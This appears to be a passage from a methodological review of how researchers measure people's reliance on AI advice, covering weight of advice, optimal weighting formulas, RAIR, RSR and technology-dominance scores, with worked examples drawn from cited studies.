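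Planting errors usually involves deception, so researchers should explain the deception afterwards and correct any false information that participants might remember or act on. Freel and colleagues debriefed participants about the partly simulated AI, and Anthis and colleagues also debriefed theirs. Marcoccia and colleagues do not mention a debriefing. Hunter and colleagues recommend debriefing after workplace drills because people who discover that they were tricked may start rejecting good advice. They also recommend checking whether anyone acted on the false advice, and keeping drills out of live settings where a mistake could be catastrophic.

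### Measuring the damage and the recovery

In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) proposes a Resilience Stress Test and tries it on data from five earlier studies. The test has two versions, one for isolated wrong recommendations and one for a lasting drop in the AI's quality.

The first version compares people's accuracy before and after they see the advice, using only the cases where the advice is wrong. In a study of art judgments, 244 people got wrong advice on five of 24 cases, and their accuracy on those five fell from 51.2% to 34.0%. In a dermatology study with the same structure, accuracy on the wrong-advice cases fell from 51.0% to 43.9% among 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in the field. These net drops equal about a third of the initially correct answers in the art study and a seventh in the dermatology study. Liu treats the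 difference between the studies as descriptive because both the tasks and the participants differed.

Participants can score well on accuracy after wrong advice just by ignoring the AI, as they can on an over-reliance rate. In the art study, participants who were more accurate after wrong advice tended to be less accurate on the 19 cases with right advice (a correlation of −0.42). Liu therefore recommends reporting performance under both wrong and right advice.

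The second version divides performance after the drop by performance before it, and averages the shortfall over time. Liu applies it to a chess experiment in which the AI was right 80% of the time for 20 decisions and 20% of the time for the last ten. In the ten decisions before the change, participants chose a good move 69.6% of the time. This fell to 20.8% over the next five decisions and recovered to 32.8% over the final five. Participants therefore retained 30% and then 47% of their earlier performance, or about 38.5% on average. Their first answers, given before they saw the advice, showed no comparable fall, so harder positions are unlikely to explain the decline.

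The 38.5% figure combines the loss of good advice with the harm from bad advice, because the starting level already included help from a good AI. Someone who rejected every bad recommendation would still fall back to what they could do alone. Comparing performance after the drop with unaided accuracy would separate the two effects.

### How a bad design shows

If the planted errors are implausible, hardly anyone follows them in any condition. The over-reliance rate is then low because of the errors chosen, and an intervention meant to reduce over-reliance can barely lower it further.

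Suspicious participants also reject wrong advice, but they come to doubt correct advice too, often after the first error they notice. Before the debriefing, researchers can ask participants what they thought the study was about and whether they believed the advice came from a working AI.

Readers can usually find an unrealistic error rate in the methods section. It does little harm if the researchers report responses to right and wrong advice separately, although participants may still have adjusted to the rate. But it becomes a serious fault if the researchers average the two and present the result as the effect of using AI.

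The lack of an unaided comparison is easier to miss, because the results can look dramatic without one. In a trip-planning study that Liu reanalysed, wrong advice lowered participants' accuracy by less than two percentage points, from 47.3% before they saw it to 45.7% afterwards. The second figure alone could suggest that the advice did much more harm. Accuracy after the advice also seemed to depend strongly on how complex the task was, but this effect was no longer statistically significant after Liu adjusted for the first answers.

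## Scoring numerical estimates: the weight of advice

When the answer is a number, such as the size of a crowd or the value of a house, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers usually score this movement with the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

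Suppose someone first estimates 100 and then sees advice of 160. Staying at 100 gives a weight of 0, and switching to 160 gives a weight of 1. A final estimate of 130 covers half the distance, so the weight is 0.5. The weight is 70/60, or 1.17, if the person goes past the advice to 170, and −10/60, or −0.17, if they move away from it to 90.

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, credit the measure to two 1997 papers, one by Harvey and Fischer and the other by Yaniv and Foster. The true answer appears nowhere in the formula, and a person who moves halfway towards a planted error gets the same 0.5 as one who moves halfway towards the truth. Researchers who plant errors should therefore calculate the weight separately for right and wrong advice. (Choices between options, where nobody can move halfway, need different scores.)

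### Where the ratio fails

If the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Fu and Hanaki asked students to estimate how much of a news article a human had written, and the weight was undefined for 116 of the 2,610 answers for this reason. Agreement may still affect people, for instance by making them more confident, but the weight of advice cannot measure this effect.

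Near-agreement causes more trouble because the resulting weight looks normal. With a first estimate of 100 and advice of 102, a final estimate of 101 gives a weight of 0.5, the same as the 30-unit revision in the earlier example. A final estimate of 105 gives 2.5, and one of 98 gives −1. Rounding or an imprecise slider movement could produce any of these. If the advice is 101 and the person ends at 110, the weight is 10. In a session of 30 questions, that one answer adds a third of a point to the person's average, on a scale where ignoring advice scores 0 and adopting it scores 1.

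Researchers have several repairs. They can drop answers with weights outside the range from 0 to 1, cap those answers at 0 or 1, drop answers where the advice was too close to the first estimate, or report the median. These choices can change the result considerably. Take five answers with weights of −0.5, 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.5:

| Treatment of the five weights | Average |
|---|---|
| Keep all of them | 0.60 |
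| Cap at 0 and 1 | 0.40 |
| Drop those below 0 or above 1 | 0.33 |

A reader would conclude from the first figure alone that people gave the advice more weight than their own estimates, and from the last alone that they gave it half as much.

Capping can also make random noise look like influence. If people ignore the advice but change their estimates a little at random, half might score −0.2 and half 0.2. Their true average is 0, but capping turns the negative scores into zeros and raises the average to 0.1. Among people who adopt the advice with similar random slips, capping lowers the average. Capping therefore tends to shrink the difference between a group that ignores advice and a group that follows it.

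Scores outside the range can also be meaningful. A person who thinks an advisor is trying to mislead them may deliberately move their estimate away from the advice. Another may take advice of 160 as a sign that 100 was far too low and that the advisor was probably too cautious as well, and so settle on a number above 160.

Dropping answers can also weaken the randomization. Whether an answer is kept depends on how close the advice was to the first estimate, which may differ between advisors, so the remaining groups may not quite match the ones the researcher randomized. This hardly matters in Fu and Hanaki's main experiment, where about 4.4% of answers were dropped with AI advice and 4.5% with human advice. They kept the negative weights. The best protection is to choose the rule before seeing the data and to report the average with and without it, along with the share of weights below 0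 and above 1.

### The same average from different behaviour

An average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone averaged their own estimate with the advice, or that half of them ignored the advice and the other half adopted it completely. If the first estimates and the advice are equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging them cuts the error variance (the average squared error, if estimates are right on average) in half. Ignoring the advice or adopting it completely does not change the error variance. Two groups with the same average weight can therefore get very different benefits from the same advice.

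The second pattern is common. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, summarise four experiments by Soll and Larrick (2009) in which people chose either their own estimate or the advisor's outright in close to half of the cases, took the simple average in about 20%, and used some other mixture in the remaining 30% or so. A histogram of the weights shows such a pattern, which is lost when a paper reports only the mean.

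Two-stage models separate whether people revise their estimates from how far they revise them. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) call these stages activation and integration. The mean weight is 0.4 if 80% of people revise and move half the distance to the advice on average, but also if 50% revise and move four-fifths of the distance. A warning label might lead some people to ignore the advice without changing how the rest use it, and only a two-stage analysis would show this.

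People who revise may differ from people who don't, so analysing only the revisers is risky. Fu and Hanaki used a Heckman selection model, which first estimates how likely each answer is to change and then uses this to correct the estimate of how far people move. The correction relies on assumptions about unobserved causes of both decisions. It is most credible when the researcher has a variable that affects whether people revise but does not otherwise affect how far they move.

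In Fu and Hanaki's data, when the gap between the first estimate and the advice was large, people were more likely to revise but covered a smaller share of the gap. Perhaps small disagreements seem not worth acting on, while distant advice seems implausible. Whatever the reason, two advisors of equal reputation could get different average weights just because one's advice tends to be further from participants' first estimates.

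Regression avoids dividing by a small number. The researcher plots each revision (final minus first estimate) against the gap (advice minus first estimate) and fits a line through the origin. Its slope is an overall weight of advice:

slope = sum of (gap × revision) / sum of (gap²)

The slope equals an average of the individual weights, with each answer counted in proportion to its squared gap. Suppose a participant moves 30 units when the gap is 60, and 5 units when the gap is 2. The individual weights are 0.5 and 2.5, with a mean of 1.5. The slope is (1,800 + 10) / (3,600 + 4), or about 0.50, because the answer with the small gap hardly counts. Answers with no gap need no special treatment.

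However, the slope mostly describes large disagreements. If people discount distant advice, as Fu and Hanaki's results suggest, the slope will be lower than the typical weight. A more flexible regression predicts the final estimate from the first estimate and the advice separately, with a constant term. The constant can account for a general shift, such as everyone guessing a bit higher the second time, which the simple ratio would wrongly attribute to the advice. A multilevel version gives each participant their own slope, which shows differences between people that a single average hides.

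### How much weight the advice deserves

Whether a weight below 0.5 is a failure to use advice depends on how accurate the person and the advisor are, though researchers often treat it as one.

Suppose both are right on average and their errors are independent. Let P be the variance of the person's errors, A the variance of the advisor's errors, and w the weight that the person gives the advice. The final estimate is then (1 − w) times the first estimate plus w times the advice, and its error variance is

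(1 − w)²P + w²A

The best weight makes this as small as possible. Its derivative with respect to w is −2(1 − w)P + 2wA, which equals zero when

w = P / (P + A)

The best weight on the advice is thus the person's own error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. Bednarik and Schultze reach the same result for normally distributed errors. In their example, the person has an error variance of 3 and the advisor has one of 1, so the best weight is 0.75. The final estimate then has an error variance of 0.75, lower than the advisor's alone. Even a much less accurate person's estimate improves the final one, provided that their errors are independent of the advisor's.

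If the person and the advisor are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the person's error variance is 1 and the advisor's is 4, the best weight is 0.2, and a participant with a weight of 0.3 is relying on the advice too much. A weight of 0.2 may therefore be ideal for an expert advised by a mediocre system, while a novice who gives an excellent system's advice a weight of 0.5 may lose most of its benefit.

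Errors are often correlated, because people and AI systems can fall for the same misleading feature of a case. If C is the covariance between their errors, the best weight becomes

w = (P − C) / (P + A − 2C)

With variances of 3 and 1, a covariance of 0.5 raises the best weight from 0.75 to 0.83, and a covariance of 1 raises it to 1, which means the person should adopt the advice outright. If the covariance is 1.2, the best weight is about 1.13, so the best estimate lies past the advice, on the far side from the person's own estimate. This happens because the person's errors are an exaggerated version of the advisor's, so the gap between the two estimates shows which way both are wrong. When the person is the more accurate of the two, a positive covariance instead lowers the best weight on the advice.

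When a participant's initial estimate and the advice are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5 even if their errors are correlated, but the correlation makes the advice less useful. Averaging the two estimates halves the error variance if the errors are independent, but reduces it by only a tenth if their correlation is 0.8.

Participants do not know these variances, and many probably overrate themselves. Bednarik and Schultze modelled a judge who overestimates their own accuracy relative to the advisor's by a factor of three. If the two are equally accurate, this judge gives the advice a weight of 0.25 instead of the optimal 0.5, and the error variance falls by 37.5%, three-quarters of the 50% reduction that the optimal weight would give.

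Choosing the wrong strategy can reduce accuracy more. In the same model, a judge who picks one estimate gets no benefit from combining them and sometimes picks the worse one. Averaging is more accurate than even a correct pick unless one party's error variance is at least three times the other's. For most advice, then, a participant who always moves halfway to the advice will do better than one who tries to work out who is right each time, even though a researcher might consider the second participant more discerning.

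To call a low weight a mistake, a researcher has to estimate the accuracy of the first answers and of the advice, and preferably the correlation between their errors. A researcher can estimate all three from a sequential experiment with known answers. The participant also needs some way of knowing how good the advisor is. Otherwise, a low weight may be a reasonable response to an unknown source that happens to be accurate.

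### Discounting people, appreciating algorithms

People usually give human advice less weight than their own estimates. Fu and Hanaki cite a meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues (2023) in which the average weight was substantially below one half and varied with the task, the advisor and the person's confidence. When judge and advisor come from the same population and nothing indicates that either is better, the best weight is about 0.5 on average. Persistently discounting such peers therefore reduces accuracy on average, although some people are more accurate than their peers and are right to discount them. A more recent study in *Communications Psychology*, announced in the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), also found that people adapt their use of advice but benefit from it less than they could.

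Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people, an effect known as algorithm appreciation. The crowd-counting experiments by Bogert and colleagues support this finding. Earlier research, such as the 2015 study of algorithm aversion by Dietvorst and colleagues, had led many psychologists to expect that people would discount advice from algorithms even more heavily than advice from other people.

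Neither tendency is universal. In the literature that Fu and Hanaki review, aversion is stronger for tasks that people see as subjective, and a 2025 study by Zheng and colleagues found no general tendency to rely on AI more than on peers in numerical estimation. The result also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. Larkin and colleagues (2022) found that people updated their decisions more after recommendations from human experts than from AI, in both medicine and finance.

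Fu and Hanaki's own experiment, at the University of Osaka, tested this with a language model. Participants read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated the percentage of each that a human had written. Ten articles were entirely human-written, ten were by GPT-2, an early language model, and ten began with human text and continued with GPT-2's. After the first estimate, participants saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or a fellow student and could revise their own. The researchers paid them for the accuracy of one answer, chosen at random from all 60 first and final estimates, so participants had a reason to take their first estimates seriously.

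The main sessions took place in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with new participants, adding advice from academic linguists and from students who had taken part earlier. Accuracy in the table is 100 minus the average distance from the true percentage. Someone who answered 50 every time would score about 60.

| Source of advice | Sessions | Participants | Accuracy of advice | Mean weight |
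|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023–2024 | 45 | 72.1 | 0.592 |
| Students in the same session | 2023–2024 | 42 | 71.9 | 0.326 |
| GPT-4 | 2025 | 42 | 72.2 | 0.505 |
| Linguists | 2025 | 44 | 69.2 | 0.551 |
| Students from earlier sessions | 2025 | 47 | 71.6 | 0.322 |

In the main sessions, participants gave GPT-4's advice nearly twice the weight they gave other students' advice, although GPT-4's was only 0.2 points more accurate on average. They knew the source but never learned the true percentages during the task, so the difference must come largely from what they expected of each advisor and how its estimates looked to them. Because the two sources gave different estimates, this is a weaker test of the source label's effect than Bogert and colleagues' experiment.

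Participants' own first estimates scored about 71, close to the accuracy of both kinds of advice, so the best weight for either source was near one half. By this standard, they gave GPT-4 about the right weight and their fellow students too little. Their accuracy rose by 3.1 points with GPT-4's advice and by 1.4 points with the students'. Fu and Hanaki attribute the larger improvement mainly to better advice. Individual answers did improve more when the advice was better, but the two sources differed by only 0.2 points in average quality, which seems too little to explain the gap between the groups. A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that participants with GPT-4's advice came closer to averaging two about equally accurate estimates.

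In the 2025 sessions, participants gave linguists somewhat more weight than GPT-4, though the linguists' estimates were about three points less accurate. (The linguists were not working for a bonus, and participants did not know this.) This result complicates any claim that people simply prefer machines for this task. GPT-4 also received less weight than in the earlier sessions. Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI detection had changed, which is possible, but they did not randomize people between years, and the 2025 participants also used ChatGPT more often and answered the questions about their beliefs before the task instead of after it.

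### Stated preference and measured influence

People who say they would rather have a human advisor may still follow an AI once they have its advice. The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes examined this in three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people, published in 2026 in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?*, describes the procedure. The researchers first asked participants whether they would prefer financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose a human. Participants then provisionally decided how much to put into an investment, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI advisor, and could change the amount. They could win or lose real money.

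In all three experiments, participants moved about as far towards the AI's recommendations as towards the human's. In the one experiment that measured trust, participants who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human advisor, but they were no less responsive to the AI's advice.

Musso (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, describes two experiments in more detail, probably the first two of the three. The first had 138 participants who made 32 investments each, and the second had 578 who made 26 each. The average weight of advice in the first experiment was 0.43. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), with 50 as indifference, and the average was 56.78.

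That average makes the contrast between stated preference and behaviour less surprising, because a group only seven points from indifference has little preference to contradict. In both experiments, Musso found that participants who strongly preferred humans or AI gave more weight to advice from the source they preferred. The finding of no overall difference cannot be read as equal influence without a confidence interval, because the experiments could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

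The preference question and the investment task also measure different things. People compare advisors to answer the preference question, but in the investment task they only have to decide whether one advisor's recommendation is useful. Someone who would have picked a human can still find the AI's suggestion sensible. Musso found that participants' stated intention to take an advisor's advice predicted their weights better than their preference between advisors did. Fu and Hanaki similarly found that people relied more on the source they expected to be more accurate at the task. Specific beliefs about the advice seem to predict behaviour better than general attitudes towards AI do.

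Preference may matter more outside the laboratory, because people choose whom to consult, and someone who avoids AI advisors never sees their recommendations. Musso and Kappes assigned the advisor at random, which was necessary to measure influence but means that their result applies only to people who have already received the advice. They did not test whether the AI's recommendations were good, so the weights cannot show whether participants were right to revise their estimates.

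The opposite mismatch also occurs. In the donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, people preferred the language model's advice but donated no differently. A weight of advice might still have shown some influence if changes in opposite directions cancelled out in the group averages.

AI may also have an advantage in conversation that it lacks when it only gives a recommendation. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share who chose that fund by more than 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisors with a financial incentive to persuade had significantly less effect. Telling participants that the chatbot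 came from a bank with an interest in their choice did not weaken its influence.

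## Scoring choices between options: switching, RAIR and RSR

A person who judges a hotel review genuine and then receives AI advice that it is fake can only keep the first answer or switch. Researchers who study choices between options therefore count answers instead of measuring how far they move toward the advice. They record whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were each right or wrong, which gives eight combinations.

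The traditional, appropriateness and dominance views of reliance label these combinations differently. The table below shows how Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) matched the labels in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. Each code's three letters stand for the first answer, the advice and the final answer, with R for right and W for wrong. The last column gives counts for an invented set of 100 cases with two options each.

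| Code | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WWW | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance | 10 |
| WWR | Appropriate | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| WRW | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 12 |
| WRR | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 18 |
| RWW | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 4 |
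| RWR | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 6 |
| RRW | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| RRR | Appropriate | Not scored | Beneficial reliance | 50 |

In this example, the person and the AI are both right on 50 cases and both wrong on 10. Only the AI is right on 30, and the person switches to its answer on 18 of them. Only the person is right on 10, and keeps the right answer on 6. The person would have scored 60% without advice, and the AI alone 80%.

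### Seven scores from the same answers

| Score | Combinations used | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | All codes ending in R, out of all cases | 74/100 = 0.74 |
| Agreement fraction | RRR, WRR, RWW and WWW, out of all cases | 82/100 = 0.82 |
| Switch fraction | WRR and RWW, out of WRR, WRW, RWW and RWR | 22/40 = 0.55 |
| Over-reliance rate | WWW and RWW, out of all cases with wrong advice | 14/20 = 0.70 |
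| Under-reliance rate | WRW and RRW, out of all cases with right advice | 12/80 = 0.15 |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | WRR, out of WRR and WRW | 18/30 = 0.60 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | RWR, out of RWR and RWW | 6/10 = 0.60 |

The agreement fraction of 82% may overstate the AI's influence because it includes 60 cases where the person already agreed with the AI before seeing any advice. The switch fraction excludes those cases, but it counts the 18 switches that corrected a mistake together with the 4 that created one.

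The 70% over-reliance rate overstates how often the AI misled people. In 10 of the 14 cases it counts, the person had already chosen the wrong answer, and in only four did they switch from a right answer to a wrong one. The AI may have stopped people in the first group from reconsidering, but the answers cannot show whether it did.

Other denominators give lower over-reliance rates for the same answers. The four switches from a right answer to wrong advice are 40% of the 10 cases in which a right initial answer was followed by wrong advice (1 minus RSR). They are 10% of the 40 initial disagreements, the denominator that Raees and Papangelis use in their appendix.

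Final accuracy is the most common score, reported in 16 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review. It shows whether advice helped but not how. If the person in the example had switched in all 40 disagreements, accuracy would have been 80%, with a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. Accuracy would also have been 80% if the person had been more discerning, switching in 21 of the 30 cases where only the AI was right and keeping their own answer in 9 of the 10 cases where only they were right.

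*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for splitting up the answers and illustrates why it matters with a study in which 240 people assessed used-car prices using an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Showing people that the photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed made them follow the advice more. But the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, and people did not get better at spotting its errors.

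RAIR and RSR together show whether people discriminate between right and wrong advice. Someone who switches at random in 60% of disagreements will have a RAIR of about 0.6 and an RSR of about 0.4. The two scores add up to about 1 at any rate of random switching. In the example they add up to 1.2, because the person switched in 60% of disagreements when the AI was right and 40% when it was wrong, which shows some discrimination but not much.

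### The experiment that introduced RAIR and RSR

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed RAIR and RSR in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* because earlier studies usually recorded only whether people's final answers matched right and wrong advice. By that measure, people can appear to have used good judgment when the AI merely confirmed what they already thought. Schemmer and colleagues also saw an ethical difference between an AI that leads someone to abandon a correct decision and one that fails to correct someone who would have been wrong without it.

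Schemmer and colleagues excluded the four combinations in which the first answer and the advice agree. If the final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. If the person instead abandons an answer that the AI confirmed, the researchers regard the result as collaboration rather than reliance.

To try out the scores, the researchers asked 200 people online to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and later excluded one of them. The AI was a text classifier with 86% accuracy, but they selected reviews so that half its advice was wrong. Participants answered, saw the advice and could then change their answer, earning 12 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only the AI's advice, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced it.

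| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The highlighting raised RAIR by about nine points, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05), and had no detectable effect on RSR. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlighting did more than make people follow the AI more often, since that alone would have lowered RSR significantly. The experiment was too small to confirm this, because their test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the change in RSR from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5. RSR could therefore have fallen by as much as RAIR rose.

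The accuracy figures give better support for their conclusion. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points after advice with highlighting and fell by 1.6 points after advice without it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). Even so, final accuracy was not significantly higher than unaided accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if people with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone, and by that standard it was not appropriate in either group. (Later tests of explanations have had mixed results.)

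They also interpret the verdict-only group's RSR of 72% as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice, but the group's RAIR suggests otherwise. These participants switched in 29.6% of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 28.1% of cases where it was wrong and they were right. Their RSR was high because they kept most of their initial answers, whether right or wrong. With highlighting, the two switching rates were 38.9% and 30.5%, which suggests a modest ability to tell right advice from wrong.

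Participants who reported more trust in the AI had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. This would be expected if trust makes people more willing to switch without helping them decide when to switch. Reporting only RAIR would have made trust look beneficial.

Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people are only slightly better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, so participants had little knowledge to check the AI against. They also suspect that asking participants for a first answer anchored them to that answer and contributed to the low RAIR.

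### Scores that depend on a few cases

In the 100-case example, RSR depends on just 10 answers. Even if those answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.6 would run from about 0.31 to 0.83. For RAIR, with 30 answers, it would run from about 0.42 to 0.75.

A more accurate AI makes the problem worse. If the AI is right on 38 of 40 cases, and a person working unaided has a 70% chance of being right on each of the other two, RSR depends on an average of 1.4 answers per person. Researchers can estimate this number in advance by multiplying the number of wrong recommendations by the share of those cases that people get right unaided. Getting 10 usable answers from someone who is right 60% of the time would take about 17 wrong recommendations.

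He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logic questions in batches of six, with wrong advice on two questions in each batch. A participant's RSR for one batch could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and was undefined if the participant's first answers to both of those questions were wrong. On the first batch, the average RSR was 0.67 among people who underestimated their own performance, 0.41 among those who judged it accurately and 0.27 among those who overestimated it. The standard deviations within the groups were between 0.43 and 0.47, close to the maximum of about 0.5 for a scale from 0 to 1. Such scores can show large differences between groups but give very little information about any one person.

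Researchers can avoid most undefined scores by pooling everyone's answers, as Schemmer and colleagues' formula does. Casolin and colleagues object that people with more eligible answers then have more weight in the pooled score. Suppose two participants each make one initial error, and one rejects the AI's correction while the other accepts it. The pooled RAIR is 1/2. If the second participant instead makes two errors and accepts both corrections, the pooled RAIR rises to 2/3, although their individual RAIRs are still 0 and 1.

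Casolin and colleagues calculated a score for each participant and averaged the scores, using 50% for anyone with no eligible answers. Researchers could instead exclude these participants or give them a zero. The choice can change the group's score considerably. If six of ten participants have an average RSR of 0.8 and the other four have no eligible answers, the group's score is 0.80 with exclusion, 0.68 with the 50% rule and 0.48 with zeros.

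Weaker participants are also more likely to have missing RSR scores, because they are more likely to get every question with wrong advice wrong initially, which leaves them with no eligible answers. Under the zero rule, a less skilled group would therefore look worse at resisting wrong advice, even though many of its members never had a right initial answer to keep. A multilevel logistic regression on the eligible answers is usually better, because it accounts for differences between participants and cases without filling in missing scores.

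A similar problem arises when a study doesn't record people's answers before they see the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance in such studies from a control group. If 40% of people without advice disagree with the AI on a case, but only 25% of people with advice do, the estimated acceptance rate is (40 − 25)/40, or 37.5%. The method assigns zero to cases where everyone in the control group agrees with the AI, which lowers the average by including cases where nobody could have moved towards the advice. It also assigns zero where people moved away from the advice, which raises the average by removing negative values.

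Even with many answers, RAIR and RSR are hard to compare between experts and novices, because each person's first answers determine which cases count. An expert's RAIR comes only from cases hard enough for an expert to get wrong at first, while a novice's also includes easier cases, where it may be easier to recognise that the AI is right.

### What RAIR and RSR leave out

RAIR and RSR leave out 60 of the 100 cases in the example, including 10 in which the person and the AI made the same mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also excludes such cases. This is reasonable for a measure of changed answers, but advice can do harm without changing an answer. If an AI repeats a doctor's wrong diagnosis, the doctor may become more certain of it and stop looking for alternatives. High scores on both measures therefore do not show that an AI is safe to use.

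With more than two options, the person and the AI can also give different wrong answers. Suppose the right answer is A, the person first chooses B and the AI recommends C. Switching to C is clearly following wrong advice, and it counts towards the switch fraction and the over-reliance rate. It does not affect RAIR or RSR, and it falls under the same one of the eight combinations as staying with B. Researchers who use questions with four options, as He and colleagues did, should report these switches separately.

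The scores also treat all mistakes as equally serious. In the example, 18 answers changed from wrong to right after advice, and 4 changed from right to wrong. If each of the 4 were a missed tumour, and each of the 18 an avoided false alarm that mattered a fifth as much, the harm (4 × 5 = 20) would outweigh the benefit (18), but RAIR and RSR would both still be 0.6.

The stakes of a task can change people's scores. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, repeated the hotel-review task with 302 people, who could earn 50 cents for each right answer. On some reviews they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, and on others they earned the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds. The possible loss lowered RSR by 6% when people saw no explanation and by 8% when they saw one written by ChatGPT. The time limit significantly lowered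 both RAIR and RSR among people who saw ChatGPT's explanations. In a statistical model covering all conditions, pressure was associated with a lower RSR but had no clear effect on RAIR. An RSR measured when little is at stake may therefore overstate how well people resist wrong advice under pressure.

A perfect score on both RAIR and RSR requires knowing who is right in every disagreement. Schemmer and colleagues accept that this will rarely be possible, and that people who cannot detect an AI's errors should follow whichever party is more accurate. In the example, the AI is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements. Someone who cannot tell which 30 does best by always switching to the AI's answer, which gives the worst possible RSR but raises accuracy from 74% to 80%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* addresses this problem by comparing people with a rational decision-maker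 who faces the same task.

### The technology dominance view

*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) calls an AI's influence on human judgment "technology dominance". It calls the harmful part of this influence automation bias and the beneficial part algorithm appreciation. Its classification names all eight combinations, including the four that Schemmer and colleagues exclude. The names can be misleading, because "beneficial over-reliance" means rightly giving up a wrong answer.

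Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, give the latest version of the approach. They replace RSR and RAIR with two odds ratios, where N is the total number of cases:

automation bias = [RWW / (N − RWW)] × [(N − RWR) / RWR]

self-anchoring bias = [WRW / (N − WRW)] × [(N − WRR) / WRR]

An automation bias above 1 means people gave up correct answers after wrong advice more often than they kept them. A self-anchoring bias above 1 means they rejected correct advice more often than they used it to fix a mistake. In the 100-case example, automation bias is 0.65 and self-anchoring bias is 0.62.

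Casolin and colleagues point out that these ratios measure the same effects as RSR and RAIR on a different scale. An RSR of 0.5 corresponds to an automation bias of 1, and the ratio grows without limit as RSR approaches 0. (Campagner and colleagues write that the ratio is 1 when RSR is 0, which contradicts their own formula.)

Campagner and colleagues prefer the odds ratios partly because they expect estimates that use all N cases to be more precise. But the other 90 cases in the example contain no information about how the person responds to wrong advice after a right answer, so the automation bias ratio is as sensitive to a single answer as RSR is. If the person had kept 7 of the 10 right answers that were followed by wrong advice, instead of 6, RSR would have risen from 0.6 to 0.7 and automation bias would have fallen from 0.65 to 0.41.

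The approach also measures how often people changed their answers and whether the changes were for the better. Dominance strength is the number of changed answers divided by the number of recommendations, or 0.22 in the example. Dominance orientation is the number of changes for the better minus the number for the worse, divided by all changes, which gives (18 − 4)/22, or 0.64.

Campagner and colleagues also use changes in confidence to score cases where the answer stayed the same. If the person and the AI are both right, the case counts as appropriate reliance when the person becomes more confident. If both are wrong, it counts when the person becomes less confident. This recovers some of the information that RAIR and RSR discard, but it can penalise people who had no reason to change. For example, a doctor who is right and completely certain on every case would get an appropriate reliance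 score of zero if the AI always agreed.

Two of the four medical studies show why agreement is a poor substitute for these measures. In one, 12 radiologists examined 120 knee scans with a simulated AI, and in the other, seven orthopaedists examined 12 X-rays for spinal fractures. Final answers matched the advice at almost the same rate, 71% in the knee study and 72% in the X-ray study. But when the AI was right and they were wrong, the radiologists usually kept their own answer, with a self-anchoring bias of 6.94 (equivalent to a RAIR of roughly 0.13), while the orthopaedists usually switched, with a bias of 0.20 (a RAIR of roughly 0.8). The X-ray study included only 84 decisions, so its figure is imprecise, but the difference is large.

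## Judging reliance against the best achievable decisions

RAIR, RSR and the over-reliance rate all depend on whether the person or the AI turned out to be right. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman point out that such scores can lead to a contradiction. If people with AI score below the AI alone, they would have done better by accepting all its advice, so they seem to have relied on it too little. But several research teams found that most errors in such experiments came from accepting wrong advice, which is over-reliance by the conventional definition.

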